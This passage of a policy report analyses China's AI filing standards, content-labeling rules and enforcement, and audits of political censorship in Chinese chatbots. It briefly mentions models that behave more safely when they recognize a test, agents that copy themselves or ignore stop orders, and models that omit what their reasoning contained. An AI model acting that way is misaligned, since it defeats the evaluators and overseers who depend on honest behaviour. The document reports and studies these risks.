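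The developer then compares the result with a threshold it chose in advance. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a group that evaluates advanced AI models, found such thresholds in every company policy it had first studied in 2024. They concerned help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that can replicate themselves or do AI research without human help. A model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards, which experts then try to get past. A single method that works reliably is a serious finding, even if many other attempts have failed.

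The two kinds of test can give opposite results for the same model, because the filing standard measures how a model usually answers, while severe misuse depends more on what the model can do. A small chatbot that often gives crude answers might fail the 90 percent test even though it couldn't provide anything that would help a terrorist. A much stronger model might score 99 percent because it nearly always refuses, yet be far more dangerous once someone gets around its refusals.

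The standard is even further from covering loss of control. GB/T 45654 applies to services that provide content, and its tests score that content. An AI agent that copied itself to another server, or kept working on a task after being told to stop, would do harm through its actions, even if every sentence it wrote was acceptable.

Capability tests are expensive, their thresholds are partly guesswork, and a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Chinese researchers do run tests closer to this kind. Concordia AI's monitoring platform, introduced in *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, is separate from the filing system and tracks leading models from China and abroad for cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks.

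### The passage on long-term risks

For a short time, the standard behind the filing, TC260-003, mentioned frontier risk. Under Chapter 4, on general provisions, companies were to pay close attention to the long-term risks of generative AI and "exercise caution toward AI that may have the ability to deceive humans", copy itself or modify itself. They were also to focus on the danger that people might use generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. The October 2023 draft did not include this passage, so the drafters must have added it in the four months before publication.

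The passage was worded as a duty, with the same verb, *ying* ("shall"), as the pass marks, but companies did not have to show that they met it. TC260-003 was a technical document with no legal force of its own, and it mattered because officials relied on it in the filing. The assessment that companies had to submit covered chapters 5 to 8. The passage was in chapter 4, so a company could complete every part of the assessment without mentioning deception or weapons. No test question, keyword or pass mark was attached to the passage, and the list of 31 risks did not include it.

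The draft national standard of May 2024 dropped this passage. In CSET's translation, the draft replaced the general provisions with an overview of the problems that generative AI services "currently face", naming cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The final standard, GB/T 45654, has no general provisions, and the passage appears nowhere in it. AI Safety in China reported the removal when the final standards came out, and concluded that they kept to the risks of models already in use and did not address emerging frontier risks.

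TC260 does not seem to have explained the decision. The drafters may simply have been removing material that didn't suit a national standard, which is supposed to contain requirements that somebody can check. Nobody had worked out how a company would show that it had been cautious about self-replication. The final text also leaves out other parts of TC260-003, including a review of the chip supply chain and a rule that companies building on someone else's model must choose one already filed. If so, the removal is weak evidence of how seriously officials take frontier risk. TC260 has since addressed that risk in a separate, voluntary framework, and AI Safety in China covered version 3.0 of it in September 2026.

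A less charitable reading is that the drafters could have made the passage testable and chose not to. They had written detailed quotas for 31 other risks, some just as vague, such as violating "business ethics". They also had the expertise. Yang Min, a Fudan University computer scientist whose name is on the drafting lists of both versions, led a study of models that behave more safely when they recognize a test. According to AI Safety in China, the study found that more capable models were more prone to do this.

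## How the labeling rules work and how well they are followed

Once a generative AI service is on the market, its operator must also label its output. This duty predates ChatGPT, since a 2019 regulation already required prominent labels on inauthentic audio and video made with deep learning. The deep synthesis provisions extended the duty to text and images and introduced a distinction between visible and hidden labels. Companies still had to guess how large a visible label should be and what a hidden one should contain, until the labeling measures and the mandatory standard GB 45438-2025 specified both.

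Qian recounts this history in *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), a study for the Oxford China Policy Lab that also examines how companies behaved in the first ten months. It is probably the most detailed account of compliance so far, though it relies on spot checks and the platforms' own figures.

In a statement that zgm.cn reposted, the CAC said labels are meant to alert people to AI content and to help trace where it came from. The visible label mainly serves the first purpose, and the hidden label mainly serves the second.

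### The visible label

A company has to add an explicit label where its service could confuse or mislead the public. OCPL points out that nobody has clearly defined what counts as confusing, but the Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (GB 45438, 2025) lists typical cases. They include chatbots, writing assistants, voice cloning, face swapping, music generators, and tools that turn a prompt into a picture or video, so the list would cover nearly all consumer products.

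The standard also requires written and spoken labels to contain "AI" or its Chinese equivalent, along with the word for "generated" or "synthesized". Text can instead carry a small mark that just reads "AI".

| Content | Form of the label | Position | Minimum size or duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Words, or a small "AI" mark | Start, end or a suitable point in the middle | Legible font and color |
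| Image | Words | Edge or corner | Letters 5% of the shortest side |
| Audio | Spoken notice, or a rhythm of short-long, short-short | Start, end or a suitable point in the middle | Normal speaking speed, or a clear rhythm |
| Video | Words | Edge or corner of the opening frames | Letters 5% of the shortest side, for 2 seconds |
| Virtual scene | Words | Edge or corner of the opening screen | Letters 5% of the shortest side |
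| Chat window or similar interface | Words | Near the content, or elsewhere on the screen | Continuous display |

A company may label audio with the Morse code rhythm for "AI" instead of a spoken notice, although most listeners would not recognize it as a label.

On a phone video 1,080 pixels wide, the label's letters must be at least 54 pixels high, which is easy to read. But the label only has to stay on screen for the first two seconds, so trimming the opening removes it.

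A chatbot can meet the requirement with a permanent notice on the screen instead of marking each reply. If the app lets users download or export content, the file must carry a visible label. The notice is lost when someone copies a paragraph from the chat window into an email.

### The hidden label

The implicit label is compulsory whether or not the content could confuse anyone. The company writes it into the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored alongside the picture or sound, in a field whose name includes "AIGC" (AI-generated content). GB 45438 prescribes seven entries:

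| Entry | What it records |
|---|---|
| Label | 1 for confirmed AI content, 2 for possible, 3 for suspected |
| ContentProducer | Name or code of the service that generated the content |
| ProduceID | That service's unique number for the item |
| ReservedCode1 | Optional security data from the generating service, such as a digital signature |
| ContentPropagator | Name or code of the platform that distributed it |
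| PropagateID | The platform's unique number for the item |
| ReservedCode2 | Optional security data from the platform |

A file may contain only one such label, with room for one distributor, so the label apparently can't record a whole chain of reposts. It also doesn't name the user, so an investigator would have to take the item number to the company. The deep synthesis provisions require the company to verify its users' real identities, and it could match the number to an account if it had kept the records.

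The digital signature is optional, and without one a platform can't easily tell a genuine label from a forged one. Someone could copy a label into the file for real footage of an accident, and a platform that trusted it would tell viewers the footage was AI-generated. The measures forbid forging labels, but the file format does little to prevent it.

The measures also encourage digital watermarks, which are signals hidden in the image or sound itself. A watermark can survive some changes that would delete metadata. GB 45438 permits watermarks but doesn't require them.

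### Duties along the chain

The generating service adds both labels and explains them in its user agreement. Under Article 9 of the measures, in AGORA's translation, it may leave out the visible label if a user asks. The hidden label stays in the file. The service must first state in the agreement that the user is responsible for labeling, and must keep the relevant logs for at least six months.

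App stores must ask developers whether an app offers generative AI and, if it does, check the developer's labeling materials. Users who post AI content must declare it and apply the platform's label. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so.

Social media and video platforms have the hardest job. They must check every upload and sort AI content into three classes:

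- **Confirmed:** the metadata contains an implicit label. The platform tells viewers that the content is AI-generated.
- **Possible:** the metadata contains no label, but the uploader declares that AI was involved. The platform tells viewers that the content may be AI-generated.
- **Suspected:** the platform finds neither a hidden label nor a declaration, but it detects a visible label or other traces of AI. It tells viewers that it suspects AI generation.

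In all three cases, the platform also writes its own name and an item number into the metadata. Even if a user says they made a clip with AI, the platform only classes it as "possible" AI content.

The third class depends on how well the platform detects AI content, and the measures set no minimum standard for detection. According to OCPL, regulators have issued only a vague, non-binding practice guide on it. A platform that misses half the unmarked AI videos on its site hasn't clearly broken a numerical rule, but a generator has if the letters in its label are 4 percent of the frame's height.

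### One video from creation to repost

Suppose a user asks a Chinese video generator for a clip of a bridge collapsing in a flood. The generator puts "AI-generated" in a corner of the opening frames and writes the generator's name and an item number into the metadata. The user downloads the clip and posts it on Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok. Douyin reads the metadata, classes the clip as confirmed AI-generated content and shows a notice beside it.

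A second user sees the clip, records it off the screen, trims the first two seconds and posts the recording on another platform. The recording is a new file with none of the original metadata. If the second user doesn't declare it as AI-generated, the new platform can rely only on its own software and human reviewers. If they miss it, viewers see a collapsing bridge with no AI label, and the police can't read the generator's name from the file.

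The label can also disappear earlier, for example when the first user pays for a version without a visible mark. OCPL found that ByteDance, which owns Douyin, runs several generators with different labeling policies. Its Dramart service explains the legal requirements to users who want a version without a visible mark. Its image and video generator Jimeng, called Dreamina in English, adds a visible mark for free users but not for paying users. Seedance 2.0, a ByteDance service for overseas markets, adds no visible mark by default, and people in China can reach it through a virtual private network.

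Users can also remove the marks with free software from GitHub or paid services on the shopping site Taobao. Some have used an AI company's own watermark-removal feature to erase that company's label. Metadata is even more fragile, because converting the file or exporting it from editing software can accidentally delete it.

### What companies and regulators report

Large platforms updated their user agreements and announced labeling functions when the measures took effect. A year later, Beijing's internet regulator reported that 68 major companies in the city used both kinds of label and could largely read each other's. By the regulator's count, companies had labeled 597 billion items when generating them and more than 800 million when distributing them (MLex, *Douyin, Weibo among 68 Chinese tech companies adopting dual AI labels*, 2026).

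Most of the 597 billion items are probably chatbot replies or images. China produced a little over 2 billion AI-generated audio and video clips in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026). Even if that number grew 14-fold in 2026, as it did in 2025, it would still be far below 597 billion. People never post most chatbot replies, so the gap between the two labeling figures doesn't mean that platforms are failing. The figures show that the big generators have built labeling into their products, but they can't be used to calculate what share of the AI content people see on a platform is labeled, because the regulator gave no total for AI content.

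*The Label Mandate*, a newsletter article by Xiong, reports that Shanghai pushed more than 400 companies to comply and that Zhejiang province intercepted over 25 million non-compliant items. Tencent acted against 570 programs, and Douyin set up two internal teams to improve its detection software, one trying to evade it and the other trying to catch the evasions. These figures also measure effort, and a rising count could mean better policing or more violations.

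### Campaigns and penalties

The measures set no penalties of their own and leave regulators to apply existing laws. The first sanctions came within three months. The CAC announced action against a group of apps on 25 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China imposed warnings, rectification orders and app-store removals* (2025). MLex's *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules* (2025) reports that regulators had summoned the operators, ordered corrections, and had some apps removed from stores or shut down.

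The table lists the main announcements since then. The February figures come from TechNode (2026), the July figures from a CAC notice of 10 July 2026, and the first September row from Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026).

| Announced | Target | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Unlabeled AI content | Penalties for 13,421 accounts, removal of more than 543,000 items |
| 28 April 2026 | Three ByteDance products | Warnings, orders to correct, penalties for responsible staff |
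| 10 July 2026 | Short videos with missing or wrong content labels | Removal of 241,000 videos, action against 21,000 accounts, 1.275 million labels added or corrected |
| 2 September 2026 | Misuse of AI in general | Removal of 5.61 million items, action against 49,000 accounts and 2,400 sites and apps |
| 15 September 2026 | A Sichuan company's mini-program | Order to take it offline |

OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), an entry in an incident database, gives a larger figure of more than 98,000 accounts removed. AI wrote the entry's summary, so the figure is best treated as a lead to check.

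The April case is the best known because ByteDance is one of China's largest technology companies. The three products were the video editor Jianying (CapCut abroad), the character chat app Maoxiang and the generator Jimeng. The CAC found that they had "not effectively implemented" labeling and had broken the Cybersecurity Law, the Interim Measures and the labeling measures, according to a rough translation of its notice in GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026). *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) lists the same sanctions as the notice, none of them a fine on the company. Reuters noted that the regulator gave no details of the penalties. The CAC also didn't explain in the notice what was wrong with the labels, so it is unclear whether Jimeng's sale of unmarked output was a factor.

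The Sichuan case is much smaller but more informative. The company ran a chatbot and image generator inside WeChat, China's main messaging app. HexCode (2026) reports in *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* that inspectors found no visible or hidden labels, and no visible labels on exported files. The company had also skipped its security assessment. Inspectors had evidently looked inside the files as well as at the screen, and without such checks the hidden label would be a formality.

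The July and September totals are poor evidence about AI labeling. The July campaign concerned a wider system of content labels for short videos. The examples in the notice are all staged scenes, such as actors posing as a single father delivering food with a child in tow, and none mentions AI. The September campaign covered fake disaster footage, vulgar content, impersonation and harm to children. The examples in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) include accounts that rewrote classic novels such as *Journey to the West* with lurid AI plots. Many of these posts would probably have led to penalties even with a correct label.

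OCPL compares the results of an earlier campaign, 960,000 items in two months, with the more than 130 million videos uploaded in China every day. The comparison is a little harsh because most uploads break no rule, but it shows why regulators rely on platforms for the daily work, with campaigns to remind the platforms that they may be checked.

### How much AI content carries a label

Nobody seems to have published a systematic audit of Chinese platforms, so the available evidence is anecdotal. In February 2026, a ChinaTalk researcher found many unlabeled AI videos on Rednote, a lifestyle app also known as Xiaohongshu. In early June, Qian still found many clearly AI-generated videos without labels on Rednote and on WeChat's video channels. These spot checks show that platforms leave some AI videos unlabeled, but are too limited to estimate what share.

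Audits outside China give some idea of how hard it is to label AI content. In March 2026 Indicator, a publication about digital deception, posted more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools on five platforms that had promised to label such material. LinkedIn and Pinterest had the highest labeling rate, at 67 percent. YouTube labeled about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images. In 2025 AI Forensics, a group that investigates platforms, found labels on about half of the AI imagery in TikTok search results and 23 percent in Instagram's, though only 13 of the Instagram posts contained AI imagery.

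Some of these failures occur because metadata is voluntary and its formats vary, which China's single compulsory field should fix. In the March audit, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labeled everything from OpenAI's models, according to a summary by IPTC, the news industry's standards body. So platforms can label content well when they recognize the metadata. But a single national format has no advantage for edited files that have lost their metadata.

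Without metadata, platforms depend on detection software, and OCPL questions its reliability. Commercial detectors scored 91 percent on wholly AI-generated images but 55 percent on real photographs with AI edits. Detectors trained on one model's images can lose up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on images from an unfamiliar model, and compression reduces accuracy further.

Platforms also label human work as AI-generated by mistake. Rednote receives more than 9 million posts a day. If nearly all of them were human and software wrongly flagged 1 percent of those, it would mislabel about 90,000 posts a day. Writers on Rednote and Weibo complain of such errors, and some digital artists livestream themselves drawing to prove that they made a picture. A platform that tightens its detection will catch more AI-generated posts but also annoy more artists, some of whom will look for ways around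 the software.

Commercial interest affects how hard a platform works to police AI content. Platforms that earn money from traffic alone have less reason to do so than Rednote, which depends on users believing that they are talking to other people. From January to April 2026, Rednote handled more than a million cases of AI misconduct, including over 800,000 accounts that AI ran automatically.

### Whether labels change what people believe

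Experiments suggest that labels have some effect on belief and less on behavior. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper about crediting AI use in social media posts, reviews research that compared labels describing how a post was made with labels warning that it could mislead. Both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts. A label that only mentioned AI had little effect on whether people intended to engage with a post. Warnings of harm, with or without the AI label, were better at discouraging people from sharing misinformation.

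China's labels identify content as AI-generated but don't warn viewers that it could mislead them. A fake flood scene carries the same notice as a cartoon cat, so viewers have to work out for themselves which one could deceive them. The separate short-video labels that the CAC enforced in July are closer to a warning because they mark scenes as fictional.

Labels also put honest users at a disadvantage. According to *Unspectacular Feed*, Schilke and Reimann found across 13 experiments that people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, even when disclosure was compulsory. Creators who earn money from attention therefore have a reason not to disclose AI use. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) points out that identical AI content can attract very different engagement depending on whether the creator discloses it, the platform detects it or nobody finds out.

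Patchy labeling could make some fakes more convincing. If viewers get used to seeing a notice on AI videos, they may take a video without one to be real. The risk would be greatest with people who work hardest to remove labels, since they are the most likely to be planning a fraud.

### What labels do for safety

Labels probably help most against casual deception. Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) describes Wang Hao, a guesthouse owner in Lanzhou who posted an AI video of a new Maybach, a luxury car, in August 2025. Old friends congratulated him, and some asked for loans. Wang, who drives a van, thought nobody would have believed the video a month later, when the rules would have required a label. The story comes from state media and praises the rules, but it is plausible that an automatic label would have worked, since Wang wasn't trying to defeat one.

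A professional fraudster will remove the label, though doing so takes some extra effort and is a further offense. The hidden label may still expose careless fraudsters, and it gives police a lead when a file reaches them intact. Neither label helps much against a cloned voice on a phone call, because the call doesn't pass through a platform that could add a notice.

Labeling offers very little protection against frontier risks. Malicious code and instructions for growing a virus work just as well with an "AI-generated" label, and a label doesn't restrain an AI agent's actions. A company can comply fully with GB 45438 without knowing what its model can do, because the standard doesn't include any test of the model.

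The rules have still given China some useful tools, including a metadata format shared by generators and platforms and a defined duty for each company in the chain that an inspector can check. Industry has begun to add its own standards. *Labeling management capability requirements for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), from the electronics industry federation CFEII, sets out how a company should manage its labels and includes a scoring example. Regulators are also extending the labeling duty to particular products. Since 1 September 2026, AI-made micro-dramas (series of very short episodes for phones) have needed a notice in every episode, according to Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國9月起施行新規* (2026).

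After a serious incident, the same metadata format could help investigators find out which service produced a file, but only if the service added the metadata and it survived. A file made with an open-weight model on a private computer may never have had any.

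## The view that the rules are political control

Human rights groups and some think tanks see the filing system as censorship extended to a new kind of product. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) put this most firmly in *The party's AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) written with money from the Human Rights Foundation. They write that in China "safety serves the state rather than the individual", and describe the filing as a pre-approval system that keeps politically unacceptable models from the public. *'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse*, published on ASPI's commentary site, The Strategist, concludes that any definition of AI safety should include protection from governments. The campaign group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) reported in July that Chinese models still reflected political and ideological restrictions, which could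 influence AI systems abroad.

### The case from the rules and their enforcement

The duty to file depends on whether a service can sway public opinion or mobilize people, not on how much its model could help a terrorist. GB/T 45654 says in its introduction, in CSET's translation, that it is mainly for such services. Qian concluded that the registry was designed to monitor AI's impact on public discourse and social stability.

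The standard's list of 31 risks begins with subversion, harm to the national image and separatism. Ryan and colleagues also looked at a set of test questions published in 2024 to accompany the standard by a Fudan University laboratory and a state standards institute, both of which helped draft the standard. The questions filed under socialist values include "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" and one about how citizens can criticize government policy without breaking the law. Ryan and colleagues treat these as examples of what the state considers unsafe. That may go slightly too far, because the standard defines a test question as one that could draw a risky answer, so a model might pass by answering acceptably. Even so, including the question about peaceful protest suggests that the testers thought it could draw a risky answer.

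The CAC, which enforces the rules, already censors the internet by making companies police their own platforms and punishing those that don't. Pan and Xu argue in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026) that the AI rules follow the same approach. They cite the CAC's own account of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, in which companies such as 360 got better at "blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content". They also cite a Carnegie Endowment finding that CAC teams auditing models focused on answers to politically sensitive questions. The lawyers and other insiders interviewed in 2024 likewise expected content security to come first.

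Two law professors working in China, Abiri and Huang (2023), gave an earlier version of this view in *A Red Flag?*, an article for the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology. They described the Interim Measures as a cautious decision to slow generative AI down, "motivated mainly by internal political reasons". On their account, Chinese regulators usually let a new internet business test the limits of the law and step in later, acting early only when the political stakes are high. Abiri and Huang considered generative AI an obvious threat to a party that wants to control information, because it can produce endless realistic text.

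Abiri and Huang welcomed the slowdown because it might ease an international race to the bottom and give other countries time to think about regulation. They held that the motive was political but that the effect could still be good for safety. The slowdown is hard to see now that more than a thousand services have completed the filing, but Abiri and Huang were right to treat motive and effect as separate questions.

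### How often Chinese models refuse

Several research teams have measured political censorship in Chinese models directly. Pan and Xu's study in PNAS Nexus covered four Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five American ones (two versions of Llama 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o). They asked the models 145 questions about Chinese politics in Chinese and English, generally asking each one 100 times. They took the questions from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports and blocked Wikipedia pages.

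When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the questions, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 percent. A summary by the think tank CEIAS gives the Chinese range as 30 to 60 percent, which leaves out ChatGLM. All the models refused less in English, but language mattered much less than country of origin.

Pan and Xu also counted answers that missed the key facts completely. One Chinese model, for example, described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. DeepSeek gave such answers about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the GPT models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8 percent, were no worse than the GPT models.

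Weaker technology could have produced some of these results, so Pan and Xu also checked 30 less sensitive questions. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these, which suggests that the larger gap on sensitive questions came from their subject matter. The study's main limitation is its age, since Pan and Xu wrote their questions in June 2023 and three of their four Chinese models date from that year.

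In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues tested much newer models with a cleverer design. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity, in matched versions that differed only in the place names and the word for the government. The same petition, for example, might be set in Shanghai, Atlanta or an invented town. They tested four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6), four American ones (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) and two small open-weight models, one from each country. The table gives the share of English requests that each group refused.

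| Group | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

General caution can't explain the first row, because the requests are otherwise identical. In one case, Kimi gave a practical framework for organizing a petition in a Canadian city, but it declined to do so for Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels.

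The Chinese models also refused 60 percent of requests for help with organizing people, compared with 33 percent of requests that only expressed an opinion. They refused more than half of the organizing requests even when the aim was to support the government. This closely fits the legal trigger, since "social mobilization capacity" covers organizing both for and against the government. But concern about mobilization would not explain why the models also refused 42 percent of requests that criticized the government without trying to organize anyone.

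Some of the study's other results are less favorable to the political-control view. American models also refused more when the setting was China, so Chinese regulation can't be the only cause. Liu and colleagues also compared political requests with other harmful requests of similar severity. The extra political strictness of the Chinese models was 18.4 percentage points, but about a quarter of all possible ways of shuffling the country labels gave a gap at least as large, and leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini made the gap disappear. There is therefore much stronger evidence that the Chinese models are sensitive to China as a subject than that they are unusually strict about politics in general.

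*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) reports that some Chinese models refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about others, but Wenxiaoyan, a popular Chinese chatbot, was another exception, with no clear pattern of this kind.

### Why refusal rates differ so much

Published refusal rates for DeepSeek range from about 2 percent to 36 percent. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reported rates of 2.5 percent in English and 2.7 percent in Chinese from July to September 2025, compared with 1.2 percent for GPT-5 and 3.9 percent for GPT-4.1. The study covered social issues of every kind, so most of its questions were unrelated to Chinese politics, but the topics DeepSeek refused most often were political ones such as freedom of speech in China and the persecution of intellectuals.

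Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, found an even lower refusal rate with very sensitive material. They asked DeepSeek-R1, in Chinese, to comment on each of 646 topics taken from an archive of articles censored in China. Twelve topics, or 1.9 percent, produced an error message or a blank reply. They counted only these as hard refusals, while Pan and Xu also counted short apologies.

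Qiu and colleagues then compared the model's written reasoning with its final answer. For another 72 topics, about 11 percent, the reasoning contained key terms from the question but the answer contained none of them. None of 20 unrelated topics showed this pattern. The measure is crude, because an answer could discuss a subject in other words, and the researchers tested no other company's model. Still, the comparison shows that a count of refusals can miss many omissions.

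Liu and colleagues had the same problem when they repeated their experiment in Chinese. The difference in refusals between requests set in China and those set abroad shrank from about 62 points to about 20. That drop may overstate the improvement, because in 23 percent of their Chinese answers the models avoided helping without openly refusing, for example by sending the user to official channels, compared with 2 percent in English.

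### Training or filters

A company can censor its chatbot by training the model to avoid a subject or by using a separate filter. Pan and Xu accessed the models through the companies' programming interfaces, so their results mix the effects of both methods. Liu and colleagues also say they can't separate the two.

The simplest way to separate a model's own censorship from the company's filter is to run the published weights on one's own computer, where the filter is absent. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) did this with DeepSeek-R1 in *R1dacted* and found that the censorship persisted. They collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but three American models didn't treat as unsafe. Because they selected the prompts for this property, the number doesn't measure how often R1 censors in general. In 97 percent of cases, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer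 favorable to China. It openly refused in only 3 percent.

Naseh and colleagues first found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83 percent of an existing set of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese topics, because many asked for something harmful. An audit that used those prompts without an American model for comparison would have counted ordinary safety refusals as Chinese censorship.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes filters in DeepSeek's official app that interrupt or overwrite answers on sensitive topics. These filters add to the avoidance the model learned in training, which outside groups have reduced by training R1 further on factual answers to the questions it used to evade.

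Ryan and colleagues compared hosts instead. They showed models 200 images, mostly on 12 sensitive subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre and the 2019 Hong Kong protests, and asked them to describe each image and its likely context. They wrote the prompts in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for comparison.

Qwen3 VL answered fewer than 30 percent of the prompts with sensitive images through Alibaba's international service. Through an American host, it answered 98 percent in English, 80 percent in Simplified Chinese and 65 percent in Traditional Chinese. GLM 4.5V blocked most of the sensitive subjects on its maker's service but answered nearly everything on an American one, so almost all of its refusals came from a filter. Some of Qwen's refusals probably came from training, because on the American host it wrote them out instead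 of returning an error. Alibaba's filter also blocked some pictures of Black Lives Matter marches and Indian farmers' protests, which have no connection with China.

Even without the filters, Chinese models often omitted key information. When shown pictures of Tiananmen, they consistently left out words such as "crackdown", which GPT-5 and Gemini were more likely to use.

The filing procedure gives companies a reason to train political limits into the model, because a company that relied on filters alone could fail the tests done without filters. Trained limits remain in the published weights, so they also affect users over whom the CAC has no power.

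Some political slant also comes unintentionally from the training data. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, tested the most popular models for bias toward text that survives Chinese censorship and found evidence of it in every one. Fortune (2026) reported similar concerns from a Nature paper on Chinese propaganda in training data, but noted that nobody had shown that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models. A model trained on the Chinese internet would probably give evasive answers about Tiananmen even without the filing requirement.

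### What the audits say about the filing

The audits leave little doubt that many Chinese models withhold political information, but they are weaker evidence that the filing requirement is the cause. Pan and Xu say their study doesn't establish causation. Their most suggestive comparison is ChatGLM, which had the lowest refusal rate of the four Chinese models and was tested in a version released before the Interim Measures took effect. But that is one model, and they note that its academic origins could also explain the difference. Chinese internet companies also had to remove forbidden material long before 2023, so a developer with no filing to complete would still have had good reason to stop its chatbot from discussing Tiananmen.

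The researchers also mostly tested versions that foreigners can reach. Ryan and colleagues couldn't use servers in China because access required a Chinese phone number or a company account. When Pan and Xu tested Ernie Bot's app by hand, they found that it could end a conversation and erase it from the user's history, which their main method didn't capture. The services filed with the CAC may well be stricter than those in these studies.

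Even if the filing caused all of it, that would show what officials use the review for, but not what else they could use it for. Customs officers who search for banned books could also search for explosives, with the right training and equipment. Officials already apply the filing to humanlike companion chatbots, where many of the worries aren't political.

The political-control view is therefore right about the main purpose of the review, as far as anyone can tell from outside. Its holders go too far if they conclude that the review can never improve safety in the ordinary sense. To support that conclusion, they would need to show that political testing interferes with other testing.

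### Whether political testing crowds out other testing

The argument that political content takes time away from other safety work begins with the limits on that time. Examiners have a limited number of hours for each model, and developers can retrain a model only a limited number of times before launch. Political content uses up much of both because it keeps changing. Chinese engineers quoted by Ryan and colleagues compared the work to Whac-a-Mole because users keep inventing new euphemisms. A company in a hurry to launch will focus on the problems most likely to make officials send its model back.

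This is plausible, but nobody outside the government knows how examiners divide their time. Political work doesn't seem to have ruined the models in other respects. ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* judged, at an earlier stage, that the leading Chinese models were close behind ChatGPT on questions that didn't trigger censorship. That shows developers could censor their models and still make them good, but not that they or the examiners also found time to test for dangerous capabilities, which a company can skip without its customers noticing.

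Political targets may also reward the wrong behavior. Since the standard limits refusals as well as forbidden answers, a model can pass most easily by giving fluent answers with no forbidden content, much like the stock replies that Naseh and colleagues got from R1.

A smooth official answer could be worse for safety than a refusal, because the user may not realize that the model has held something back. Training a model to leave out of its answers what its own reasoning contained could also make it less honest on other subjects. That would matter to examiners assessing its dangerous abilities, who would have to rely partly on what it told them. None of these audits tested whether the omissions spread to other subjects, so this part of the argument is still speculation.

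The last part of the argument is that the CAC has a strong reason to keep test results secret, because publishing the questions that models failed would reveal a list of sensitive subjects along with the forbidden answers. Outsiders then can't check whether examiners looked for anything else. CSET noticed a more general decline in openness, with China's standards body often waiting months to release the full text of new standards for generative AI. GB/T 45654 appeared about two months after the government issued it.

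Politics can't explain all of the secrecy, however. The Fudan test set shows that researchers can publish politically sensitive questions in China. Governments and companies elsewhere also hold back some details of tests for biological weapons, because the details could help an attacker. The CAC could publish how many models it had tested for weapons risks, and how many had failed, without revealing any political questions.

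### The reply that the list is broader than politics

Defenders of the rules can point out that the same 31 risks also cover discrimination, privacy and commercial harm. Of the eight risks in the socialist-values group, only three are plainly about protecting the state: subversion, national security and image, and separatism. Those three account for 150 of the 1,130 test questions the standard's quotas require, or about 13 percent. The other five include terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography, which many democracies also restrict.

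GB/T 45654 also has requirements that would look ordinary in a European consumer law. Users must be able to stop a company from training on what they type, and doing so through a settings menu should take no more than four clicks. Parents must be able to limit the time children spend on services meant for children. Companies must have a person in charge of intellectual property, and the assessor interviews that person.

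These provisions refute the claim that the rules are only about politics, but they don't show that officials enforce every part equally. The keyword quotas give more weight to socialist values. The audits and the CAC's own campaign reports also suggest that political mistakes get the most attention, so a developer probably faces less trouble if its model insults older people than if it insults Xi Jinping.

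The reply is also a poor answer to the crowding-out argument. Questions about age discrimination and trade secrets take up testers' time just as questions about separatism do. If testers don't test for weapons or loss of control because they lack time, adding other risks to the list leaves less time for both, even if each added risk is worth testing for.

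## The view that filing is light and serves industry

Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China’s Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that, roughly, China has strict rules about political content but is lenient with companies in most other respects. In Zhang's view, the country's AI rules help the industry more than they restrain it.

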